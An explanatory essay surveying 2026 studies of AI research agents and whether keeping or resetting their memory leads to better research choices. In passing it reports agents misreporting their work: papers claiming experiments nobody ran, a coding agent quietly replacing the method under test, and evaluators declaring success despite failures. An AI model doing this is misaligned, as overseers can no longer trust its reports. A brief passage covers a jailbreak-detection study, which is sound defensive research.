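*TasteVal* also records how often each Researcher canceled an experiment.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Canceled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30x | 23.6 | 1.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72x | 23.9 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x | 25.3 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29x | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Experts (best attempts) | 1.00x | 48.8 | 5.38 |

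The experts canceled about one in nine of the experiments they proposed, Opus 5.5 about one in fifteen, and GPT-6 Astra about one in 180. Part of the difference comes from how they divided the work. The experts typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment, which made it hard to drop a single idea partway. Fable 5.1 usually canceled an experiment only when there was a bug.

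Canceling an experiment is only one way to abandon a dead end. A Researcher can also let the experiment finish and never return to the idea. GPT-6 Astra lost little time by finishing nearly every experiment, because it ran about 24 in 40 hours, an average of less than two hours of processor time each. The same habit would waste much more time in the probe project, where one experiment might mean a month's work on a cleaner dataset.

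The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Suppose a change to the probe raises its accuracy from 81% to 82%, but identical runs range from 79% to 83%. A model that has never measured this range may spend the next month building on a change that did nothing. The range fits in one line of text, so it should be easy to pass from one episode to the next once somebody has measured it.

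More thinking may help models decide when to stop an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5 that had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. It often predicted the numerical result and listed the conditions under which it would end the experiment. It canceled 3.40 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary version. It was also 1.38 times as efficient with processor time, although the confidence interval (0.86–2.18) includes no improvement. A stopping rule, like a prediction, can go into the handover summary. The week-ten model could then use its predecessor's criteria for failure to drop a line of work, even if it doesn't remember the decision to start it.

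### What the Researcher remembered

*TasteVal* is already partly episodic, because the software starts the Coder anew for each experiment and shuts it down after the report. To test whether dividing the work this way hurt results, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran Opus 4.8 as a single agent that wrote its own code and read its own logs. Its multiplier was 0.80x alone and 0.84x when it directed the Coder. The ratio between them was 1.05, with an interval of 0.69–1.67, which is too wide to show which arrangement was better. The single agent cost about half as much but was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score.

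On these tasks, there is no sign that steering through written reports is worse than steering with firsthand experience of the code. But the same Researcher continued throughout the run, with a working context of up to 200,000 tokens. When this filled up, the software used the model provider's compaction if there was one, and otherwise deleted the oldest messages apart from the task instructions. The Researcher could also reread its notes and all the reports. In preliminary tests, models with much larger context windows did just as well under this limit. These results don't show whether a *new* Researcher could have taken over halfway through.

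A simpler arrangement that Jaffe and Sherburn built for older models comes closer to that. On every turn, the software gave the Researcher the task and the earlier experiments with their outcomes, and the Researcher proposed only the next experiment. OpenAI's o1 and o3 each did as well in this arrangement as in the standard one. The evidence is weak because both had multipliers below 0.1x, and losing access to its earlier reasoning does little harm to a model that already steers badly. Repeating the comparison with Opus 5.5, clearing its context after each experiment, would be much more informative.

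In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a task, the descriptions and scores of a run's earlier experiments, and the description of a new experiment, and asked them to predict the new experiment's score. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the estimated limit that random variation places on accuracy. A model that took no part in a run can therefore learn a fair amount from the record about what will happen next. However, they left out experiments whose descriptions referred to earlier ones, and the history may matter most for those.

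### When nothing keeps score

The Researcher in *TasteVal* normally knows what it is trying to improve and can measure it within minutes. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, so the model knew that it existed but not how to calculate it. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison still had access to the score. Both models usually built a substitute test. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden dataset. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

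Even this version had a correct score. Open-ended research often has none, and models have done much worse at it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other called for a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and processors for its experiments. The original authors then reviewed its papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1.

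The same model came close to the expert baseline in *TasteVal*, where it also had less than a week. In the NeurIPS experiments it again handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. The researchers who wrote the original papers found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the model made poor decisions about what to do with them.

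One problem was that the agents gave up on ideas too easily. The detector agent considered and discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In his experience the signals the agent tried do fail, so it was probably right to drop them, but it was wrong to conclude from a few failures that nothing else would work.

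The agent kept this conclusion, although more than a hundred hours remained. The personality agent also committed early. It had planned 36–48 hours of exploration but stopped exploring after five, when its first method gave some basic positive results. A reviewing model read both agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This differs from the escalation of commitment that Staw found among business students, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

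The reviewing model's rejections do not show that it could have reliably signaled when the agents should start again, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too. Kirgis and colleagues also required each agent to submit a paper and gave it no way to report that the project had failed, which may have contributed to the negative result.

Few of these failures look like memory failures. The agents could have started a helper with a clean context and no knowledge of the failing approach, but they rarely did. A software fault also reset the detector agent fourteen times and the other agent five times, and after each reset the agent continued from its project files and a short summary of the error. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers, but a difference would have been hard to detect from two rejected papers on different questions. The agents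 did lose track of some instructions when the software compacted their context, including rules about how long to explore.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A second attempt at the detector, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results, although it found a realistic dataset. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little to test the most promising one properly.

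Newer models have not solved the problem. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists from several fields each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Nine agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, attempted fifteen of these with no time limit. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on eleven of its fifteen papers. Lee and colleagues name insufficient backtracking as a recurring weakness. The standard was strict, since missing one condition meant failure, and GPT-6 Astra did the grading. But the agents had less to decide than in the probe project, because the scientists had already chosen the direction and told them the conditions.

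### Dropping the idea or fixing the bug

The detector agent's haste is a familiar problem. *Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, reports that models often abandon an idea after one negative result. First experiments rarely work, and the most likely reason is a bug. The system also made the opposite mistake and kept training with the same methods round after round when results were mediocre.

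Both mistakes can come from misjudging why something failed. According to *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), research agents usually reduce the record of a failed experiment to a single guess about the cause, then get stuck in local trial and error. The paper proposes listing and ranking several possible causes before deciding what to change. When the probe failed eight trials out of ten, such a list could have prompted somebody to check the data loader before dropping the design.

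*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes in more detail how such decisions go wrong. Trehan and Chopra used six agents, running on models from 2025, to try to turn four AI research ideas into finished papers. The agents shared a folder, and each saw a list of its files and chose which to read, much as the week-nine model would search the project record. Three of the four attempts failed.

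In one attempt, a program was meant to plan by searching through possible futures, including those that depend on chance. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The programming agent treated this as an error and replaced the search with a simpler, standard method, so the project continued without the idea it was meant to test. An evaluating agent later noticed the substitution, and also that the test was too easy, because the new method and the old one both avoided every accident. In another attempt, the existing method used for comparison performed 95% below its published level, partly because of a programming error, but the agents went on with the comparison anyway.

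The successful attempt began with an idea similar to the probe project's. Trehan and Chopra's agents tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt contradicted one another. The method did not work well in the first experiment, and the agent responsible for revisions then changed the question from how to build the detector to why it failed. Well-trained models refuse harmful requests in nearly the same words every time, so their answers look consistent and the detector misses the attack. This explained 73–97% of the missed cases, depending on the test. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for papers with AI authors.

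The probe project may need this kind of change of direction, and an agent made it from a written record. The NeurIPS detector agent also turned a failure into a negative result, but it claimed that a whole class of methods must fail because a few had, whereas the jailbreak paper identified how one method fails.

One success doesn't show that models can do this reliably. Trehan and Chopra had picked the idea because it looked easy to carry out, and they had to step in when the agents overlooked meaningless output. They also made most of the decisions to end failed experiments, so the revising agent seldom had to. The agents' records were sometimes misleading, too. When the evaluating agent relied on the programming agent's reports instead of the raw logs, it tended to declare success despite obvious failures. In the probe project, a summary based on Friday's optimistic report would carry the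 same mistake into Monday's work.

### From two days to six months

Short feedback loops make many of these weaknesses harmless. After a low score in *TasteVal*, the Researcher can abandon a dead end by going back to its best earlier solution, without deciding why the idea failed or whether the whole approach has a future. The models' advantage also does not fade within the 40 hours. Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0x and 2.4x at every cutoff Jaffe and Sherburn use from 10 hours onward.

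If the probe project produced one clean score a week, it would have 26 scores after 26 weeks, only slightly more feedback than Opus 5.5 gets from the roughly 24 experiments in a single *TasteVal* run. Weeks spent on a cleaner dataset would produce no score. The laboratory also has to decide what to measure. A probe can become steadily more accurate on a set of test questions without getting better at catching the lies that worry the laboratory.

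Long projects can also drift. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), an essay on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, through steps that each make sense on their own, ends up comparing ways of wording prompts. The essay proposes that such agents keep an explicit record of the original question, the current hypotheses, the evidence for and against them, any unclear evidence, and what they consider established. This record would make a good outline for a handover summary, because each new model could compare the week's plan with the original question.

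Early mistakes also last longer. The NeurIPS detector agent made its decisive error in the first fourteen hours, and that error shaped the remaining five days. In the probe project, the week-one model might rush through six approaches and write that all six had failed. A persistent agent might at least remember how quickly it had tested them, but the week-two model would see six approaches already ruled out, and so might every model after it. The week-one model could prevent this by recording how large each test was and what result would justify trying the approach again.

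However, a weekly reset gives the project regular chances to start again. The NeurIPS agents had such chances but did not use them. When the laboratory sets aside an episode for direction, it could give the model the original question and the raw results but not the current plan. If the model proposed something different, the people in charge would have a reason to reconsider the plan, though they would still have to judge whether the new proposal was better.

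## Does keeping the project's history lead to better choices?

To measure how a weekly reset affects decisions, a laboratory could copy the probe project in week nine. One AI researcher would continue with its working context intact, while another with the same weights, files and budget would start from the handover summary. Several months later, outside researchers could judge which had made better decisions. No published trial appears to have made this comparison over weeks or months. The closest trials last from half an hour to a few days, and most also change something besides memory, such as the files the fresh model receives or the way the software assigns work.

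### The designer and the newcomer

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) compared two groups, models that had designed experiments and fresh copies that had only read about them. Six models each received seven recent papers on natural language processing and their code. Each model studied every paper twice, once alone and once as a team of separate copies, and proposed five small experiments each time. One attempt failed, leaving 83 sets of five experiments, or 415 in total. For each experiment, the model wrote a *registration* stating a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, and a threshold the result had to pass. It then estimated the chance of passing and ranked its five experiments from most to least worth pursuing.

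A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and got results from 412. This made it possible to check the rankings, whereas in ordinary research nobody learns how the rejected experiments would have turned out. Three auditor models judged how sound and valuable each experiment was.

For every set, a fresh copy of the same model made its own forecasts and ranking. It saw the paper and the five registrations, but not the code or the reasoning behind the proposals, and it could not search the literature. A model in week ten of a project would be in a similar position if it received a detailed experimental plan but had no memory of devising it.

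Kanke compared the forecasts using the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between each forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails.

The agents that had designed the experiments scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from forecasting every experiment at the average pass rate for the other papers. The fresh copies did almost as well as the agents. The difference was −0.006 (95% CI −0.021 to 0.009), so the agents' extra reading and searching had no measurable benefit. The average forecast of fresh copies of all six models scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents. However, the interval includes a useful advantage for the agents of up to 0.021, almost half of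 the 0.048 by which they beat the average pass rate.

The rankings gave a similar result. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favorite experiment in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the auditors' favorite about as often (a difference of 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15), and so was the fresh copy's first choice.

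All of this happened at the start of a project, when the agent could remember its reading but had no results of its own. A model in week nine would lose much more by starting fresh. Each registration also had to be detailed enough for a different agent to carry out, so the fresh copies had better notes than most handover summaries would provide, and Kanke acknowledges that this may explain part of the forecasting result. Models did all the judging, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test. The rankings did not decide which experiments ran, so an agent with a real budget might have thought harder about them. For the probe project, *RTASTE* suggests that a fresh model can forecast an experiment about as well as its designer if the designer writes it out in full.

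### Obvious experiments come first

Kanke also measured how obvious the proposals were by asking each of the six models, given only the paper, to list ten follow-up experiments. Of the 415 proposals, 44% matched something on these lists. One paper described a faster way for a model to generate text and argued that the method was correct. All eight sets of proposals from the four larger models began with the same check of that argument. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. The judges considered 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have listed.

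The agents tended to write down their obvious ideas first. The first proposal in a set was on one of the lists in 61% of cases, and the fifth was in 35%. Agents ranked their first proposal highest in 47% of sets, and fresh copies ranked it highest in 39%. A handover summary that lists options in the order the week-nine model generated them may therefore steer its successor toward the most obvious one. Shuffling the options would be an easy precaution.

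One result suggests that newcomers judge unusual ideas less generously. When an experiment went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, fresh models made it their first choice less often than chance, while the agents that had proposed such experiments chose them about as often as chance. If the week-nine model has an unusual plan, it should probably explain at some length why the plan deserves a week.

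The handover summary also needs to give each experiment's measured difference alongside its verdict, because the verdict depends on the threshold. Four sets of proposals for one paper each included an experiment on whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three models acting as reviewers read all four results as support for this. Three of the experiments required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, but the fourth required 8 and failed. A week-ten model that read only "failed" in the summary would draw the wrong conclusion.

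### What earlier projects can teach

Decisions made after a project has some history are harder to study because published papers leave out most of them. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them from Git repositories, which store saved versions of a project's code. Their dataset, ResearchTrails, contains 13,271 decisions from 599 projects behind NeurIPS papers. A typical decision might be to add a term to a training objective or to test the method on a deeper network. By the end of the recorded history, 76.3% of the decisions were still in effect. Researchers had replaced 12.1% with a later choice that served the same purpose and abandoned 11.5% without a clear successor. The true share of abandoned ideas is probably higher, because an idea that researchers try and drop without saving the code leaves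 no trace.

Gong and colleagues gave the first decisions of a project to a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and asked it to propose the next one. Another model compared the proposal with what the project's researchers had done, awarding up to two points for changing the same part of the project and up to two more for making the same kind of change. Scores rose as the model was given more of the earlier decisions, but leveled off after about three to five.

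The histories in ResearchTrails describe changes to the code and contain few results, so this finding may not mean that a short list of recent decisions is nearly enough for choosing the next one. Gong and colleagues kept the code from researchers' notebooks but not its output, and for log files they stored little more than the file's location. For the probe project, such a history might show that the laboratory changed the dataset, then the layer, then the dataset again, but not what it found each time. A longer history could still help if it included findings, even if more code changes alone would add little. A stronger model might also make better use of a long history.

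The more useful result concerns lessons from *other* projects. Claude Opus 5 read the decision histories of 19 projects and wrote general advice, which Flash-Lite used on 134 projects it had not seen. The averages below cover predictions made after one, two and three earlier decisions.

| What the model received besides the project's own decisions | Average similarity (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 |
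| Lessons drawn from the final papers | 1.33 |
| Lessons drawn from the histories with their order shuffled | 1.35 |
| The two most relevant histories themselves | 1.44 |
| Lessons drawn from the histories in their true order | 1.62 |

Lessons from the histories beat lessons from the final papers by 0.286 points, and the papers' lessons were no better than having no lessons. Shuffling the decisions removed almost all the benefit, so the order in which researchers made them mattered. One lesson was to build a small, simple problem when several causes could explain the same result. In an example with GPT-5.6 Sol, such lessons changed the model's advice from trying a remedy to identifying which component needed repair. The probe project faces the same choice in week nine, when it can either try a fourth repair or investigate why the first three failed. Because this advice is not specific to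 one project, a laboratory can include it in every handover summary or train it into the weights.

Like the scores in *IdeaTaste*, these measure similarity to what people did, not quality. The researchers later abandoned or replaced nearly a quarter of the recorded decisions, and a model would get full marks for predicting any of them. Nobody carried out the predicted decisions to see whether they worked.

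### Keeping everything or starting with nothing

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, more directly tested the effect of keeping a project's history. Five AI agents worked through sequences of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity data from different sources, with 30 minutes for each task. In one version the agent kept its conversation, code and files from task to task, and in the other a fresh copy began every task with an empty folder.

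Qin and colleagues put all the scores on a common 100-point scale. Besides the final result, they measured how quickly an agent found good solutions by averaging its best score so far over the whole time allowed:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*B*</sup> *r*(*t*) d*t*

Here *B* is the length of the task and *r*(*t*) is the best score reached by time *t*, or zero if the agent doesn't yet have a valid solution.

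| Agent | Gain from persistence, average over the task | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

After a quarter of the time, the persistent agents led by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline, their lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Much of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner, 9.2 minutes sooner for Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues counted only the improvement after the first working solution, persistence became a slight disadvantage for every agent. The history helped agents get started, but there is no sign that it improved their later choices. Qin and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once.

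A reset would remove less in the probe project than it did here, since the week-ten model keeps the code and the data. But the model may have more to relearn, because it is continuing a months-old project instead of starting a new half-hour task.

In a second experiment, which was more like a handover, every task began with a fresh session and the agent received only cards written after earlier tasks. Each card contained a claim, the evidence for it, how confident the writer was, when it applied, and when it might fail. Some agents received relevant cards, from the same sequence of tasks, others received cards from an unrelated sequence, and others received none. Relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution than unrelated cards did, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but those three then found good solutions more slowly. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, showed the opposite pattern. Relevant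 cards did not consistently improve the final results, and for two of the agents unrelated cards helped about as much.

One possible reason, judging from the transcripts, is that very specific cards made Sonnet keep to a weaker type of forecasting model, and in other cases agents applied an earlier lesson where it no longer held. The cards had a space for noting when a lesson applies, so writing this down is not always enough. The week-ten model would also have to test inherited advice before relying on it.

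### A fresh director for every round

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes SLA, a system in which an Advisor decides what to try and several Workers carry it out. By design, the Advisor keeps no memory of its own between rounds. The software stores every candidate program and its score, and it starts each round by opening a new Advisor session with a summary of recent attempts, grouped by direction. The summary separates ideas that ran and failed to help from ideas that never ran properly, so a bug does not count as evidence against a direction. The session ends after the Advisor assigns experiments.

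SLA ran on budgets of up to a billion tokens. One task was to make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. SLA averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs, while the best of three rival systems averaged 1,276, and SLA's worst run beat all nine of theirs. Two of the rivals kept agents in long-running sessions, so a director without memory can compete with systems that have it. But the third rival also used a fresh agent for each attempt and averaged 1,343 cycles, so starting fresh does not by itself explain SLA's success.

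Zhang and colleagues ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In one, the Advisor had to search the full chronological record instead of receiving the summary, and further progress on the cycle-counting task fell by 23% from one starting point and 69% from another. Removing the Advisor's assignments also slowed progress, because Workers repeatedly built the same feature. In a single full-length run, letting Workers read everything led to a result 224 cycles worse than SLA's average. As Zhang and colleagues point out, every agent in these variants still started fresh. The results therefore show that the choice of what to hand over matters, but not whether agents would have done better by remembering earlier work.

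One of their examples shows how keeping history can go wrong. A rival system made its last improvement on another programming task after 231 million tokens, but kept running until it had used a billion. In 98% of its final 1,500 sessions, the agents did no work. They had decided that their solutions were optimal, and each time the software restarted an agent, it resumed the conversation in which the agent had decided this. A weekly reset would have cleared the conversation, but a note declaring the solution optimal might still have stopped the agents from working.

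An agent can also use resets to make several independent attempts. *RE-Bench*, a set of machine-learning tasks with fixed scores published by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, let evaluators compare one long attempt with the best of several short ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues more recently studied coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. At first an agent improved faster than a method that drew independent solutions, but it fell behind as the session grew, so several shorter sessions could do better than one long one for the same cost. This works when a score can identify the best attempt, as it could among repairs to the probe.

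### A director that remembers, with a written tree

Arbor, the system described in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), takes the opposite approach to direction. A long-lived coordinator directs short-lived agents, each of which tests one hypothesis. The coordinator keeps a tree with broad directions near the root and specific experiments at the tips. Each entry records a hypothesis, the code that tested it, the result and the lesson. When an experiment ends, the coordinator also revises the lessons on the branches above it, so a single failure can change its assessment of a whole direction. The agent running an experiment may fix its code but may not change the hypothesis, because the result would then no longer be evidence about the original hypothesis.

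Arbor got better final results than Codex and Claude Code, each working as a single agent for the same 48 hours, on all six of its research tasks. One task was to improve a program that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Arbor raised the program's accuracy from 45.3% to 67.7%, while Claude Code, with the same underlying model, raised it to 53.3%. Some of this lead may be luck, because Arbor accepted a new version only if it did better on the same held-out questions used for the final score.

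This is weaker evidence for a persistent director than it looks, because Arbor's coordinator begins each round by rereading the tree, partly to avoid depending on a compressed version of its own conversation. Jin and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to managing hypotheses in a lasting tree and passing lessons up through it, and a fresh coordinator could read the same tree. Running Arbor with a new coordinator each round would show how much the coordinator's own memory adds. *TasteVal* made a similar comparison between a Researcher that relied on a Coder's reports and one that did everything itself.

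### Going back to week five

*ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, adds a way to return to an earlier version of the whole project. Its agents work in segments, each starting with an empty conversation, a compact memory and a folder of working files. Between segments, the agent decides whether to continue from the current files or restore an archived set, and whether to extend the existing approach or try another. One agent was training image-recognition networks to distinguish icebergs from ships in satellite data. When more work on them stopped helping, the agent restored an earlier version and trained a different kind of model on what the networks had already learned, which eventually led to a much better result.

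On 22 machine-learning competitions, the full system earned a medal 80.3% of the time. Without the step that chooses where to resume and in which direction, the figure fell to 66.7%. This ablation kept the compact memory, so it provides little evidence about the value of remembering. It suggests that an agent benefits from regular chances to reconsider its direction and the means to act on its decision. The probe project could have both if the laboratory saved a working copy every Friday. Even if a handover summary recorded that the week-five version was better, the week-ten model would need the saved files to go back to it.

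The Huawei team also tested how good these decisions were. For one competition, they returned to seven points in a past run and tried all four combinations of current or archived files and old or new direction. They ran each combination three times, for four hours each time. The agent's original choice was best, or tied for best, at five of the seven points. Random guessing would be right at about two, or more if there were ties. One of the agent's two apparent mistakes had proved useful in the original run after a little more than five hours, so the four-hour test was too short to show this.

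### Remembering what is still true

Tests of memory systems often measure only whether a model can recall facts. In *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents*, Milosevic (2026) ran such a test on conversations of up to 15,000 messages about biomedical research. At 10,000 messages, the whole conversation no longer fit in the models' context windows. A system that kept the ten most recent messages and a running summary of the rest still answered 70–85% of questions correctly. Searching the old messages worked well for early facts but failed on every question about the current state of the project. For example, it returned the original significance threshold of 0.05 instead of the stricter 0.001 that had replaced it.

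A model searching the project record in week ten could make the same mistake and use a setting that the laboratory dropped in week four. The handover summary should therefore list the current settings, and the record should mark old ones as replaced.

Another approach is to keep what the agent has produced and discard the record of how it was made. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) reports that this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 43.9% to 49.7% on long computer tasks and from 49% to 56% on web research. Scientific projects may benefit less, because a failed repair often leaves no useful product. They would also still need a list of what failed, like Mishra-Sharma's.

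### Why two days may not predict six months

Even within these short experiments, early results could be misleading. The persistent agents in Qin and colleagues' study lost almost all their lead within half an hour. SLA trailed its best rival on all four of its large software tasks after a quarter of the budget, but finished ahead on all of them. Over six months, a persistent agent might develop an intuition about the data that a two-day test couldn't reveal, or it might stick to a mistaken plan for much longer.

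A six-month trial would also be expensive, and its outcome would be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once because a single long run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Their tasks were scored automatically, but human experts would have to decide which of two probe projects had the better direction, and experts often disagree about research proposals. If persistent agents really did better in 60% of matched pairs of projects, a trial would need about 190 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level.

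## Who sets the direction in automated research today?

People already divide a lot of research work between themselves and models, and the division shows which decisions they have been willing to hand over. The two facts that matter in each case are who chose the direction and where the memory of earlier work was kept.

"Direction" covers decisions of very different sizes. In the probe project, somebody had to decide that the laboratory should build a lie detector, and somebody had to choose a measure of success, such as accuracy on medical questions. The choice between a fourth repair and a cleaner dataset comes after both. A model could make choices of that last kind every week for six months without making either of the first two decisions.

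### What the laboratories hand over

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running about 25 hours for every eight hours its research staff worked. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

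OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that people set the direction, because planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That count doesn't distinguish changing a plan from correcting a file path, but it does show that someone was usually watching the agents during these tasks.

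Anthropic describes a similar division in *When AI builds itself*. The company claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. It thinks people still have better research taste, including a better sense of when an approach is a dead end.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means level 4, at which a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.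 At level 5, the model would find the problem itself, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached level 5.

A model can therefore "lead" work whose goal it had no part in choosing. If the laboratory wrote "make the probe work on medical questions" and the AI researcher did most of the rest under supervision, that would count as level 4. The scale is also poor at detecting a change in who sets the agenda, because level 5 combines choosing the problem with deploying the solution unsupervised. A model that picked its own problems but needed a person's permission to deploy would not reach level 5. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents, which may not record a goal that two researchers settled over lunch.

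Outsiders can check little of this. The evaluation organization METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

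Anthropic tested smaller decisions in an experiment that resembled a handover. From sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher began an unproductive detour. Several Claude models read only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which had access to how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51% of cases and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

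Each model was new to the problem, as the week-ten model would be, although it could read the earlier work itself and not just a two-page summary. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the person took a wrong turn, so many sensible alternatives would have looked better in hindsight. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is not like for like, and the improvement between models is more informative than the 64%. The experiment also covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to start.

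### One number to improve

Published research systems show more clearly where the memory is stored. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses nearly the shortest possible episodes. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. The software then takes a few earlier programs and their scores from a database and prompts a model to suggest a change. It runs the result, stores it with its score, and starts again. The model retains nothing between calls. Yet this search found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, which applied a 1969 algorithm twice.

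The arrangement works because the database holds almost everything that matters about an earlier attempt, namely what the program does and how well it scored. The next call can use both. A half-formed suspicion about a program adds little when the software can run it.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, applies a similar loop to training a small language model. A person writes the instructions and sets a fixed test. An agent edits one file, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's error on unseen text falls. Otherwise it restores the old version. The agent can work overnight in one long session, so the system isn't strictly episodic, but a fresh agent could take over using the saved code and a table of results.

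The rule for keeping changes discards anything that does not improve the result within five minutes of training, including a step that would have made a later improvement possible. It would rule out a month's work on a cleaner dataset. An agent with a perfect memory would face the same obstacle under the same rule, so the limit here comes from the measure that a person chose.

### Ten problems that people had named

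Anthropic used agents to reduce ten alignment failures, which was harder than editing a program because the agents had to develop new training methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes how the work passed from one short run to the next. People chose the failures and the benchmarks for each. For each failure, four agents wrote a survey of earlier research, and then five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, searched in parallel for better methods for up to 48 hours.

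Every attempt was a fresh session. The agent read the record, ranked several candidate methods and wrote a short paper about its first choice. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. In its next session, the agent had a memory file of what it had tried and how each attempt had scored. It could also read the survey, a leaderboard, and a forum where all five agents posted their results and code.

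The short papers are a useful addition to such a record. The software froze each one before the agent saw any results, so the agent could not revise its reasons to fit them. The probe project could do the same by saving the plan each model writes on Monday and passing it on unchanged with Friday's results.

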